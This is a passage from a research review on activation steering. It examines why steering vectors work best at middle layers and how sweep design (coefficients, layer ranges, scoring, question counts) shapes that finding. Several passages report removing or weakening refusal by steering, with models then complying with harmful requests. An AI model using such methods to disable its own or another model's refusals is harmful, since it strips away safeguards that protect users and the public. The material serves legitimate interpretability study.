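Two studies come closer to separating the explanations, because they tried late vectors other than the usual difference in means. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a version of Gemma 2 9B that its researchers fine-tuned to report when someone is steering it. They tracked how an injected vector changes on its way up the network, and found that it gradually turns towards a direction shared by different concepts. They then skipped the journey and added a vector directly at layer 41, at the very end of the 42-layer model:

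| Vector added at layer 41 | Probability of reporting steering |
|---|---|
| The injected vector as the intervening layers would have changed it | 0.503 |
| The original vector | 0.326 |
| Random noise of the same length | 0.309 |

At layer 41, the original vector does barely better than noise, whereas the transformed one reproduces the effect of ordinary steering from the earlier layer. The model's output can therefore still be changed that late, and the original vector is weak because it hasn't gone through the processing in between. The remaining-depth explanation predicts this result, unlike the commitment explanation.

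However, this evidence comes from only one model and one unusual behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma to report that steering is present, and a short report like this is simpler than a sycophantic answer. Repeating the comparison for refusal or sycophancy at several late layers would be a much stronger test.

Sinii and colleagues tried a different approach. They trained a separate vector for each layer, so every layer had a vector suited to it. Besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, in per cent, with layers counted from 0:

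| Where the vector enters | Qwen (28 layers) | Llama (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| After the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| After the best layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| At a relative depth of about 0.8 | 37.5 (layer 21) | 21.4 (layer 24) |
| After the last layer but one | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| After the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |

In Qwen, steering with only one layer remaining achieves 88% of the best layer's gain, and steering with none remaining achieves 59%. The corresponding figures for Llama are 65% and 23%. These results are hard to reconcile with strong commitment, since a suitable vector can still improve the answers after more than nine-tenths of the network has run. They also limit how much of the weakening can be explained by the number of remaining layers. In Qwen, going from eleven remaining layers to one reduces the gain by about three points,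 while going from one to none reduces it by more than seven further points.

The researchers then tested which paths the vector trained for Qwen's second-to-last layer needs. With one block remaining, the path expansion has two terms, the direct path and the path through the block. When they added the vector after the final block instead of before it, only the direct path was left, and accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they let the vector skip only the attention part of the block, more than half of the gain remained, so a single feed-forward part can produce much of the gain. Llama showed a similar pattern, but its attention part seemed to work through several heads together.

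These vectors had advantages that a difference in means lacks. Training could find whatever strategy worked at a given layer, including starting with "To". The models could also already solve many of the problems, and part of the gain may come from making their answers less random. If Qwen always chooses its most probable token, it scores 24.8 without steering, 38.7 with the vector after the last layer, and 39.6 with the vector one layer earlier, so the sharp drop after the last layer nearly disappears.

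The maths results therefore show that steering can work in late layers with a good vector, but not that it would work equally well for an abstract behaviour. A fair comparison would train vectors for refusal or sycophancy at each layer and score them on questions where starting every answer with the same word could not improve the score.

### When more layers get in the way

Having more layers after the steered one does not always make steering more effective. Among the vectors Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen, the one at the first layer scores five points below the one at layer 16, even though 27 layers follow the first.

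Steering may weaken partly because later layers alter the shift it causes differently in different contexts. Sinii and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely the shift at each token matched the average shift. For the vector added after Qwen's first layer, the similarity was 0.96 one layer later but had fallen to 0.31 by layer 25, meaning that the shift's direction varied much more between tokens. The shifts became more alike again in the last two layers.

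The shift a steering vector causes in later layers also differs from the vectors trained for those layers. The shift caused by the layer-14 vector had a similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one for layer 20. But vectors from every layer except the last produced similar average shifts at the output, with similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's similarity to the others was only about 0.21. Later layers seem to turn many different vectors into much the same result, which a last-layer vector has to achieve in another way.

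Some parts of the network counteract steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha found a head in layer 17 of Gemma that removes ideas related to harm while the refusal vector is adding them. Lad and colleagues point to research on self-repair, in which later components partly make up for damage to earlier ones. If a model can compensate for a missing layer, it may also compensate for an added vector. Such compensation may also explain Llama-3.3-70B's recoveries from steering.

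A single normalisation step can matter more than the number of layers left. Vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen scored only about 21, while those for layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. Sinii and colleagues traced the low scores to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, which weakened any vector passing through it. They recovered most of the lost score by adding a trained vector just after that step.

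## How much of the middle-layer peak comes from the way sweeps are run?

Some of the middle-layer peak may come from how the experiments are run, rather than from the properties of language models discussed so far. Researchers running a layer sweep have to choose a coefficient, a range of layers, a way of scoring the output and a number of test questions. Each choice can favour some layers or change which layer scores best.

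### One coefficient for every layer

The coefficient is the most obvious possible cause, because the residual stream gets longer as it passes through the network. In GPT-2-XL, its norm (the length of the vector) grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, almost a fivefold increase over that range. Many other models show similar exponential growth, though in some the norm falls again in the later layers. The growth may arise because each layer reads a copy of the stream that the model has rescaled to a standard size. That copy lacks the original scale, so a layer can't easily cancel what earlier layers added, but it can outweigh it by adding something larger.

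The same rescaling determines how much a steering vector matters to later blocks. They respond to the vector's size relative to the stream:

relative push = α‖v‖ / ‖h(ℓ)‖

Suppose the stream's norm is 100 at layer 10 and grows by 4.5% per layer. The table compares a vector with a fixed norm of 10 to one whose norm grows at the same rate as the stream's, both with α = 1.

| Layer | Norm of the stream | Relative push, fixed norm | Relative push, growing norm |
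|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 155 | 6.4% | 10% |
| 30 | 241 | 4.1% | 10% |

By layer 30, the fixed vector has lost more than half of its relative strength. A sweep that uses the same vector and coefficient at every layer therefore favours early layers, and its best layer will tend to be too early.

Most sweeps take a new vector from each layer, and the norms of these vectors needn't follow either column. Panickssery and colleagues equalised the norms across their seven behaviours but kept the differences between layers, to preserve the "natural norm" of the activations. They used a constant multiplier to find the best layer and tried other multipliers only at that layer. If they equalised the norms separately at each layer, the vectors for all seven behaviours had the same norm there, so any bias caused by that norm would appear in all seven curves. The agreement between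 the curves would then be slightly weaker evidence for a real peak.

That setup was probably biased against early layers. Early in the network, the answer position contains little besides the letter, and the letters roughly cancel in the average. An early vector should therefore be very short, and adding it with a multiplier of 1 would barely change the residual stream. This would make the early side of the peak look steeper than it is.

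Short vectors can't be the only reason early layers steer badly, though, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the earliest layers steered badly even with vectors scaled to the residual stream's norm.

The best depth can also differ between sweeps that use a constant coefficient. *SEAL* (2025) steers reasoning models away from needless reflection and changes of approach, with a coefficient of 1.0 throughout, and finds that middle-to-late layers work best.

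Some recent studies scale the steering strength to the norm of the residual stream. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, warn that a single fixed strength can be negligible at one injection point and overwhelming at another. They set the size of the added vector to a fraction of each token's norm. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a fraction of the average norm at the chosen layer. The two methods can give different strengths because the beginning-of-text token often has a far larger norm than ordinary tokens, and an average that includes it will be too high for the rest.

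### When stronger steering does less

If a stronger push always had a larger effect, correcting for the norm might be enough to make layers comparable. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show why this isn't so. They analyse a simplified model in which the steered stream goes straight to the unembedding, so the score of each token z changes in proportion to α:

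score of z = original score + α·m(z)

Here m(z) is how strongly the vector favours that token. After the softmax, the token's probability p(z) changes at this rate:

dp(z)/dα = p(z) · (m(z) − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as the vector favours it more than average. But increasing α moves probability towards the most favoured tokens, which raises the average. Sooner or later the average overtakes every token except those at the very top, and their probabilities start to fall.

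Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens that belong to it, which leaves a range of strengths where steering works well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions.

When the best coefficient differs between layers, a sweep that uses only one coefficient can rank the layers wrongly. In a hypothetical example, steering works equally well at layers 10 and 20 if each uses its best coefficient, which is α = 3 for layer 10 and α = 1 for layer 20. A sweep with α = 1 would rank layer 20 higher, and a sweep with α = 3 would reverse the order.

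The useful range of strengths varies a lot between models. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 chat models on multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty and power-seeking. In the 8B model, the share of answers showing the trait rose up to a strength of about 2 and then fell. In the 70B model, it rose up to about 6. A strength of 4 would therefore be past the peak for the 8B model but not for the 70B model.

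For their layer sweeps, however, Hao and colleagues used only strengths of 1 and −1. They call this choice arbitrary and expected other reasonable strengths to give the same pattern. The best layers were 15 of 32 in the smaller model and 29 of 80 in the larger one, which fits the usual middle-layer peak. But if the range of useful strengths differs as much between layers of one model as it does between these two models, another strength could have given different best layers.

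### Layers left out of the search

Researchers often leave early or late layers out of a sweep to save computation, and they often justify this by citing earlier papers. If steering works well at one of the omitted layers, the sweep will miss it.

Hundia and colleagues searched layers 10 to 31 in all three of their models because steering at earlier and later layers had been relatively ineffective in previous work. If layers are numbered from 0, this range leaves out the first ten and last ten of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and covers 52% of the network. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B have 32 layers each, so the range leaves out only the first ten and covers 69%.

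The lower limit of this range matters for Llama. Sadeghi and Becker found that truthfulness steering in the same model worked best at layer 10, at the edge of the range. Sinii and colleagues found that layer 9, just outside it, worked best for maths.

Hundia and colleagues cite two earlier papers, one of which is the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues. That study excluded the last fifth of the network by assumption, so it isn't separate evidence against very late layers.

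Other researchers narrow the search much further. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) considers only layers 16 and 20, which it takes from prior work. Its search also stops as soon as any setting produces coherent text that expresses the trait strongly enough, so the result can depend on the order in which settings are tried. Xenos and colleagues use layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in their other two models, citing earlier findings instead of searching over layers.

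Studies like these can show that a middle layer works, but they aren't further evidence that the middle works best. If many researchers choose middle layers because earlier papers used them, successful middle-layer experiments will accumulate even if other layers are just as good.

A search limited to some layers might miss a better one outside that range, as results from *COLD-Steer* (2026) suggest. The paper compares only layers 15 and 30, because performance often varied most in intermediate and later layers. One version of its steering method usually worked better at layer 30, while another worked better at layer 15. A search that stopped at layer 20 would have missed the better layer for the first version.

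Leaving layers out of a sweep doesn't always push the result towards the middle. Skipping early layers moves the best remaining layer later, and skipping late layers moves it earlier. Skipping both ensures that the best layer tested lies somewhere in between, but it can't make performance drop on both sides of a layer within the tested range. A drop on both sides is therefore better evidence for a peak than which layer scored best.

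### Letters, full answers and fluency

How researchers score the output could also affect where the peak appears. Many sweeps use multiple-choice questions because each answer needs only one token. This format can underrate late layers because steered tokens never feed back into the model.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, suggest another way the multiple-choice format could favour the middle layers. Early layers may still be processing the question while late layers are already selecting a letter, so the middle layers may be the ones that determine the content of the answer.

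However, middle layers also do well in tests without answer letters. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) measures how often a model refuses malicious instructions when it is steered at each layer with a vector taken from that layer. Two steering methods worked best at about layers 8 to 13, which the paper describes as the middle of the network, and were weaker at earlier and later layers. So the multiple-choice format can't explain every middle-layer peak.

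A fairer test would compare layers in the same model under two measures, but few such comparisons exist. Xu's analogy study comes close, since the graded sweep and the count of analogy words gave different best layers. The word count doesn't measure whether the answer makes sense, so it may be high when steering adds analogy words without producing a good analogy.

How a model picks its tokens can change the shape of the layer-sweep curve, as it did for Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector in Qwen.

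Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis gives one reason for such disagreements. In their simplified model, most individual tokens lose probability when steering gets too strong, but the total probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising. The same layer could therefore appear oversteered when measured by one word but still improving when measured by every related word.

Steering for a vague behaviour also needs a fluency check, because a judge may mistake incoherent text for success. Hundia and colleagues note that nonsense can score highly for hallucination. They accept a steering strength at a layer only if at least 29 of 32 answers are reasonably fluent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* requires an average coherence score of at least 75.

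A fluency limit affects layers differently depending on how much steering them damages the text. In Zhou and colleagues' MDLM, steering the last layers had a weaker effect but also did less damage. With a separate strength for each group of layers, an experimenter could steer the last layers harder within the fluency limit and perhaps close some of the gap in effect. If all layers must share one coefficient, raising it could push the more sensitive layers past the limit first.

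The best layer for one kind of question may also have no useful effect on another. Hao and colleagues wrote new questions meant to resemble real use, some with two options and some open-ended. Their vectors clearly changed the answers to the original multiple-choice questions but made no obvious difference on the new ones. We learn very little from ranking the layers when steering has no reliable effect.

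### What 50 questions can tell apart

Even a well-designed sweep has sampling error. If a model gives the target answer on a proportion p of n questions, the standard error of that proportion is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, this comes to 0.057, or almost three questions. The true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.91. These are the standard errors for several numbers of questions:

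| Questions | SE at p = 0.5 | SE at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Panickssery and colleagues use 50 questions per behaviour. Hundia and colleagues use 50 for multiple choice and 32 for open-ended answers, while *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* chooses its layer and strength using only five. For averages of probabilities or ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the error is at most as large as the table gives for counted answers.

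Comparing two layers on the same questions removes some of this error, because a question that is hard at one layer tends to be hard at the next. Only the questions on which the layers give different results help distinguish them. If there are m such questions out of n and the layers are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √m/n. For m = 5 and n = 50, that is 0.045, so the gap has to be about 0.09 to look convincing. Even a gap that large is weak evidence here, since one or the other layer would do better on all five questions by chance one time in 16.

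In a hypothetical sweep, the score peaks at 0.90 at layer 13 and falls by 0.02 with each layer further away, and each of the other layers differs from layer 13 on at least five questions. Layers 9 to 17 score within 0.09 of the peak, so eight neighbours are indistinguishable from the best layer. These nine layers make up more than a quarter of a 32-layer model. If the score fell by 0.05 per layer, only layers 12 and 14 would be that close.

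In real sweeps, the gains can be too small to rank layers reliably. In Hundia and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the best layer for sycophancy raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.88, a difference of one question out of 50. For corrigibility, accuracy was already 0.86 without steering, so steering at any layer could correct at most seven answers.

Noise and the choice of search range can also produce a false middle peak when the best layers are averaged over many behaviours. If steering worked equally well at every layer from 10 to 31, noise would determine which layer scored best in each sweep, and the average over many sweeps would be 20.5. That is a relative depth of 0.64 in a 32-layer model and 0.49 in a 42-layer one, so the averages could also suggest a difference between models that doesn't exist.

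Noise of this kind would be unlikely to give seven separate behaviours almost the same best layer out of 32, as in the main Llama 2 sweep. It casts doubt on whether layer 13 is better than layer 12 or 14, but not on whether layers around 13 are better than layers near either end of the model.

### Tuning the strength at every layer

If the constant coefficient causes the peak, choosing the best strength for each layer should flatten it. Cui and Chen did this in three 32-layer models on 15 tasks: ten on social bias, three on moral judgement, and one each on truthfulness and sycophancy. For each task, they found questions that the unsteered model got wrong and subtracted the average activation for its wrong answers from the average for the correct answers.

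One study tested layers 8 to 25 with strengths from 0.25 to 32 and recorded each layer's accuracy at the strength that worked best for that layer. In nearly all the tasks and models, accuracy was highest in the middle, around layer 14 (relative depth 0.44), and lower in earlier and later layers.

Cui and Chen's results are strong evidence that using a constant coefficient doesn't create the peak. If layer 8 did badly only because its vector was too short, multiplying the vector by up to 32 should have helped. A shortage of questions probably doesn't explain the peak either, since they used up to 2,400 for training and a third as many for choosing the layer and strength. Trying many strengths gives every layer several chances to score well by luck, but that should help weak layers at least as much as strong ones.

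The experiment tested no steering strengths between 1 and 4, so a layer that works best at 2 would look worse than it is. It also skipped the first quarter of the network and about the last fifth. Two of the three models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so their results aren't fully independent. All the layer comparisons use multiple-choice accuracy. Cui and Chen found smaller but consistent gains on open-ended answers to the ten bias tasks, though they don't report a separate layer sweep for those answers.

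Sadeghi and Becker's sweep fills some of these gaps, because it covers most of the network and doesn't use answer letters. With the same relative push at every depth, truthfulness steering still peaked before the halfway point in all three models, while sentiment steering stayed strong in late layers. Equalising the push therefore doesn't remove the middle peak, though not every target has one.

Training the vector itself has a larger effect on the peak than tuning its strength. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for each layer, the best layers were still in the interior of the network, but a vector after the first layer gave 81% of the best layer's gain in Qwen and 72% in Llama. Subramani and colleagues' fitted vectors also produced a plateau rather than a peak. Much of the usual peak's height therefore seems to come from how researchers obtain their vectors, and relatively little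 from using the same coefficient at every layer.

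## Which targets are steered better outside the middle?

Other targets besides sentiment can also be steered well outside the middle. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the layers where steering works vary so much between concepts that testing every concept at the same layer can make steering look unreliable. The clearest exceptions to the middle-layer pattern are vectors that push towards a particular word, which work best near the end of the network, and vectors that set the model's task, which work best near the start.

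### From London to Paris

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts whose correct continuation is a single token. At each layer, Billa applies the logit lens and counts how often the correct token already ranks first:

A(ℓ) = prompts for which the lens at layer ℓ ranks the correct token first / all prompts

If the lens at layer 20 gets 30 prompts out of 100 right, A(20) is 0.30. Billa calls this measure linear accessibility.

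In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, A is zero through layer 15 for all five prompt families, then rises steeply. To test steering, Billa chose one answer per family, such as "November". The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean activation on prompts with other answers. Billa then added the vector to the activations on prompts with other answers and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

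| Family | Example prompt | Peak of A (layer) | Steered towards | Best layer for steering | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | 0.71 (24) | November | 24 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = | 0.69 (23) | 9 | 23 | 0.13 |
| Word changes | The opposite of hot is | 0.51 (24) | thin | 23 | 0.24 |
| Analogies | hot is to cold as big is to | 0.45 (24) | dark | 24 | 0.15 |
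| Geography | Paris is the capital of | 0.28 (25) | Spanish | 22 | 0.08 |

Steering at layer 13, halfway through the model, raised the probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and by nothing measurable for the other four families.

The layers in this table are more reliable than the effect sizes. The vectors for "thin" and "dark" are based on only four and three prompts, and another table in the same paper gives a rise of 0.16 instead of 0.35 for sequences at layer 24. But accessibility also peaks in the last quarter of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in each model steering tends to be stronger at layers with higher accessibility.

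Billa also tried to make models answer "Paris" where the right answer is "London", using 20 prompts for each city. Steering Gemma at layer 22 (relative depth 0.85) made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13 left the example completions unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 (0.81) and failed at layer 8 (0.50).

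These results, like the maths vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained in late layers, count against the idea that the model's next token is already fixed by then.

### Vectors that point at the answer

Billa explains the late peak by what the steering vector does when it reaches the unembedding. Let C(h) be the token scores that the final rescaling and the unembedding produce from a stream h. If C is close to linear, then adding a vector d gives:

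C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The effect of steering then depends on C(d), the scores the vector produces by itself. If C(d) gives "Paris" a high score, adding d makes "Paris" more likely. A concept is output-aligned if its vector gives the right token a high score in this way.

One of Billa's steering failures illustrates the argument. On prompts about odd and even numbers, the lens in Gemma gets up to 27% of answers right, but steering towards "odd" has almost no effect. When Billa applied the unembedding to the steering vector, "odd" ranked below 13,000th among about 256,000 tokens.

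A concept could also be present in the stream without being output-aligned. To look for such cases, Billa trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the stream before the unembedding reads it. Combining its accuracy with the lens's gives three regimes:

| Does the trained network find the answer? | Does the lens find it? | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method works |
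| Yes | No | A difference in means fails, but other methods, such as sparse-autoencoder features, might work |
| Yes | Yes | A difference in means works |

Billa writes that at layer 15 the trained network exceeds 70% accuracy in all five families while the lens is still at zero, which would explain why steering fails in the middle of Gemma. But the 70% figure can't be right for word changes and analogies, where the network's best accuracy at any layer is 65% and 63%. Accuracy there first passes 50% at layers 19 and 20 respectively, so at layer 15 the answer may not have formed yet.

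Accessibility and steering both increase with depth, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. Billa therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes each quantity's straight-line trend with the layer number ℓ:

r(A, S given ℓ) = [r(A,S) − r(A,ℓ) r(S,ℓ)] / √[(1 − r(A,ℓ)²)(1 − r(S,ℓ)²)]

Here S is the steering effect and r is an ordinary correlation. Across 130 combinations of layer and family, r is 0.51. Within individual families, r is between 0.65 and 0.87 for four of them but only 0.37 for geography, where it could be due to chance.

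This control is weaker than it sounds, because neither quantity follows a straight line. Suppose two quantities are both 0 through layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 on, for unrelated reasons. Removing the straight-line trend across layers leaves the same values in both, so their partial correlation is 1.

Comparing different concepts avoids this problem. Across 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", concepts with higher peak accessibility were also easier to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.86 in Gemma. Much of that correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detects and steering has no effect on. Among the 12 with a peak above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.52 in Gemma but stays above 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

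The argument leaves out most of the network, since C(d) is only the direct path from the vector to the unembedding. This simplification is reasonable near the end of the network, but not for vectors that work mostly through later blocks, like the refusal vectors that Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied.

C(d) also doesn't depend on where d enters the stream. A vector from layer 22 makes the same direct contribution to "Paris" whether it is added at layer 22 or layer 13. Output alignment therefore explains why late layers are a good *source* of vectors for single answers, but not why late layers would be the best place to add those vectors. Billa always extracted and injected at the same layer. Adding the layer-22 vector at layer 13 would separate the effect of the source layer from that of the injection layer. If this argument is right, the vector should still work there unless the layers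 in between cancel it.

Billa's main comparison also adds each layer's vector at its natural length, so a larger coefficient might have helped at layer 13.

### Vectors that name a task

Some short answers are steered best at early layers rather than late ones. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that steering worked best near the start of the network for 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and past tenses. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

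Nadaf used function vectors, which are meant to capture what a model picks up from worked examples in its prompt. Each vector is the difference between the mean last-token activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. Nadaf added the vectors to the model's activations on prompts without examples, at a range of layers and with coefficients from 0.5 to 5, and counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared within the first few tokens.

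Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, within the first quarter of all six models. The logit lens revealed the answers only at layers 28 to 32. At the best layer and strength, accuracy for past tenses ranged from 82% to 98%.

Both studies use prompts like "The opposite of hot is", but Billa's vector makes the model say "thin" whatever the question, while Nadaf's helps it give the right answer, which is "cold" here and a different word on other prompts. Making one fixed token more likely can't do that, so the later layers have to work out the answer. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the vectors, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy produced only incoherent lists of tokens.

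The contrast supports the explanation based on remaining depth, because a vector that sets a task must be followed by most of the network, while one that already points at the answer needs no more processing.

Nadaf's results also conflict with Billa's regimes. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens didn't reveal the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. In five of those, a trained network couldn't recover the answer either, and Billa expects every method to fail in that case. The regimes may therefore hold only for vectors that stand for an answer.

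It's less clear how much information about the task these vectors add. Every prompt already contains a word that names the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", and steering succeeded mostly on tasks the models could partly do without it. The vectors might just make the model answer briefly and directly, in the style of the worked examples. Adding the antonym vector to prompts about capitals would help show whether the vectors encode the task itself.

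Either way, the results are evidence against the claim that early layers generally yield poor vectors. Nadaf took each vector from the layer where it was added, so layers 2 to 8 must already contain something useful for these tasks.

### Behaviours in the same small model

Billa's layers seem to be much later than the ones that work for behaviours, even in models of the same design. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tested corrigibility vectors at each layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The behaviour increased most per unit of the steering coefficient at layer 14, a relative depth of 0.54, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for Billa's five families.

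Billa steered the base version, so instruction tuning could account for part of the gap. A sweep of both kinds of target in the same version, with the same relative strength at every layer, would show whether it does.

Billa tested steering on one behaviour, refusal, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. Subtracting the refusal vector had almost no effect at layers 0, 1, 2 and 5, but a large effect from layer 8 onwards. So refusal can be steered from the middle of this model, but the effect kept growing with depth, and the sample answers in which the model complied came from steering at layer 13.

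This test only weakly supports output alignment. Instead of A, Billa measured how well the refusal vector separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which doesn't show whether the vector favours any particular token. Billa also found that, on the single-token tasks, a trained linear classifier could separate the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing.

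Better evidence comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They gave an output score to each of 100 sparse-autoencoder features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The score is high if amplifying a feature makes the model more likely to produce the tokens the logit lens associates with that feature. Scores were near zero in the first half of both models and high in the last third. High-scoring features also steered better, but the researchers judged steering by counting the same logit-lens tokens, so the test favours those features.

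They avoid this circularity by also using AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering towards 500 concepts. These are the scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at relative depths of 0.48 and 0.74:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

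Without a filter, the later layer's features steer better, probably because more of them promote their own tokens, but the middle layer's features steer better once the weakly aligned ones are removed. Output alignment seems to help at both layers without making the later one the best place to steer. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter may keep different concepts at each layer.

To extend Billa's account to behaviours, researchers need a version of A that doesn't depend on one correct token. Billa suggests adding up the lens's probability for every token that fits the target, or averaging the measure over each step of a longer answer. For refusal, the tokens could include "cannot" and "sorry". If output alignment also determines the best layer for behaviours, this total should rise at the same depth as ratings of the model's full answers. For corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B, the total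 would have to rise by layer 14, earlier than the lens could read any of Billa's five families.

### Four behaviours in three models

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, compared layers for four behaviours in models with 28 to 32 layers. They were mainly interested in why steering vectors push some inputs the wrong way. Their explanation uses the matrix of second derivatives of the steering loss:

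H = ∇²ᵥ L(v)

L is the average of −log p over a set of prompts, where p is the probability that the steered model begins its answer with a token typical of the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. In directions where H shows strong curvature, a small change to the vector can cause a large, erratic change in behaviour. Azizi and colleagues therefore kept only the part of each difference in means that lies along the 15 flattest directions they found, and rescaled that part to the length of the full difference.

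The table gives the best layer for these flattened vectors, its relative depth, and the share of inputs they pushed the wrong way, averaged over ten strengths.

| Target | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0.75), 0% | 16 (0.50), 50% | 15 (0.47), 47% |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (0.50), 50% | 14 (0.44), 25% | 19 (0.59), 59% |
| Less toxicity | 10 (0.36), 36% | 20 (0.63), 63% | 21 (0.66), 66% |
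| Refusal | 20 (0.71), 71% | 10 (0.31), 31% | 8 (0.25), 25% |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the best layer varies systematically by task, but the table only partly supports this. They tried three layers for each combination of model and task, and those choices sometimes predetermined the result. In Mistral, they tried layers 19 to 21 for sycophancy and layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal, so the best layer they found for refusal had to be earlier.

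In half of the cells, even the best of the three layers pushed at least 50% of inputs the wrong way, so those cells are weak evidence of where steering works. In the other six, the best layers are at relative depths of 0.47 and 0.75 for the two sentiment cells and between 0.25 and 0.44 for the four cells covering other behaviours. Sentiment was also steered best at later layers in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep.

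Steering refusal in Llama worked best at an early layer, even though layers 16 and 20 were also candidates. Azizi and colleagues scored refusal by the probability of a single first token, "I", so a single-token score doesn't automatically favour late layers.

### Two kinds of refusal

Parts of a single behaviour can also respond at different depths. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated refusals of harmful requests from refusals to answer questions like "What is your system prompt?" in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They switched off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with each kind of refusal, one layer at a time, at three of the model's 42 layers.

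A language model rated how far the answers complied, from 0 to 5. These are the increases after switching off the matching features:

| Layer | Relative depth | Harmful requests | Questions about the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | 0.48 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

Switching off the features for refusing harmful requests had no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layer 20, much as the concept-formation explanation predicts. At layer 31, switching them off also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova think that by this layer the features represent the language of refusal more than the kind of request.

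The evidence that the other kind of refusal responds earlier is weak. Each kind had only 20 test prompts, and the 95% interval for the effect at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to +0.55, which includes zero and the layer-9 value. A different measure reverses the order. Formal refusals of questions about the model fell by 25 percentage points at layer 20 and by 15 at layers 9 and 31, a difference of two prompts.

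They also added the harmful-request vector to prompts about the model. At layer 20, the model still refused, but its refusals cited harm and illegality instead of the fact that it is a language model. Of the four layers they tried (20, 25, 28 and 31), only layer 20 gave coherent text at every strength. This is evidence against steering at late layers, but since they tried no layer before 20, it is not evidence that middle layers work better than early ones.

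### The best layer moves with the strength

Khindkar and Povarova repeated this injection in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how many words and phrases per 100 tokens were about harm or typical of refusing harmful requests. The rate was 1.72 without steering.

| Layer (of 26) | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.79 | 6.37 |
| 16 | 4.29 | 2.32 |
| 18 | 2.71 | 1.99 |
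| 20 | 1.79 | 0.30 |

Layer 16 has the largest effect at the lower strength. Layer 12 has the largest effect at the higher strength, where at least 40% of the answers at layer 20 are incoherent. The numbers are rough because each cell has only ten prompts. Khindkar and Povarova say that only layer 12 gives coherent text.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, 2025) saw the same shift when they suppressed talk of scientific concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The more strongly they suppressed the related sparse-autoencoder features, the earlier the best layer was. Spreading the suppression over several layers worked better than using any single layer. They suggest that when a topic disappears early, the remaining layers can restore normal language.

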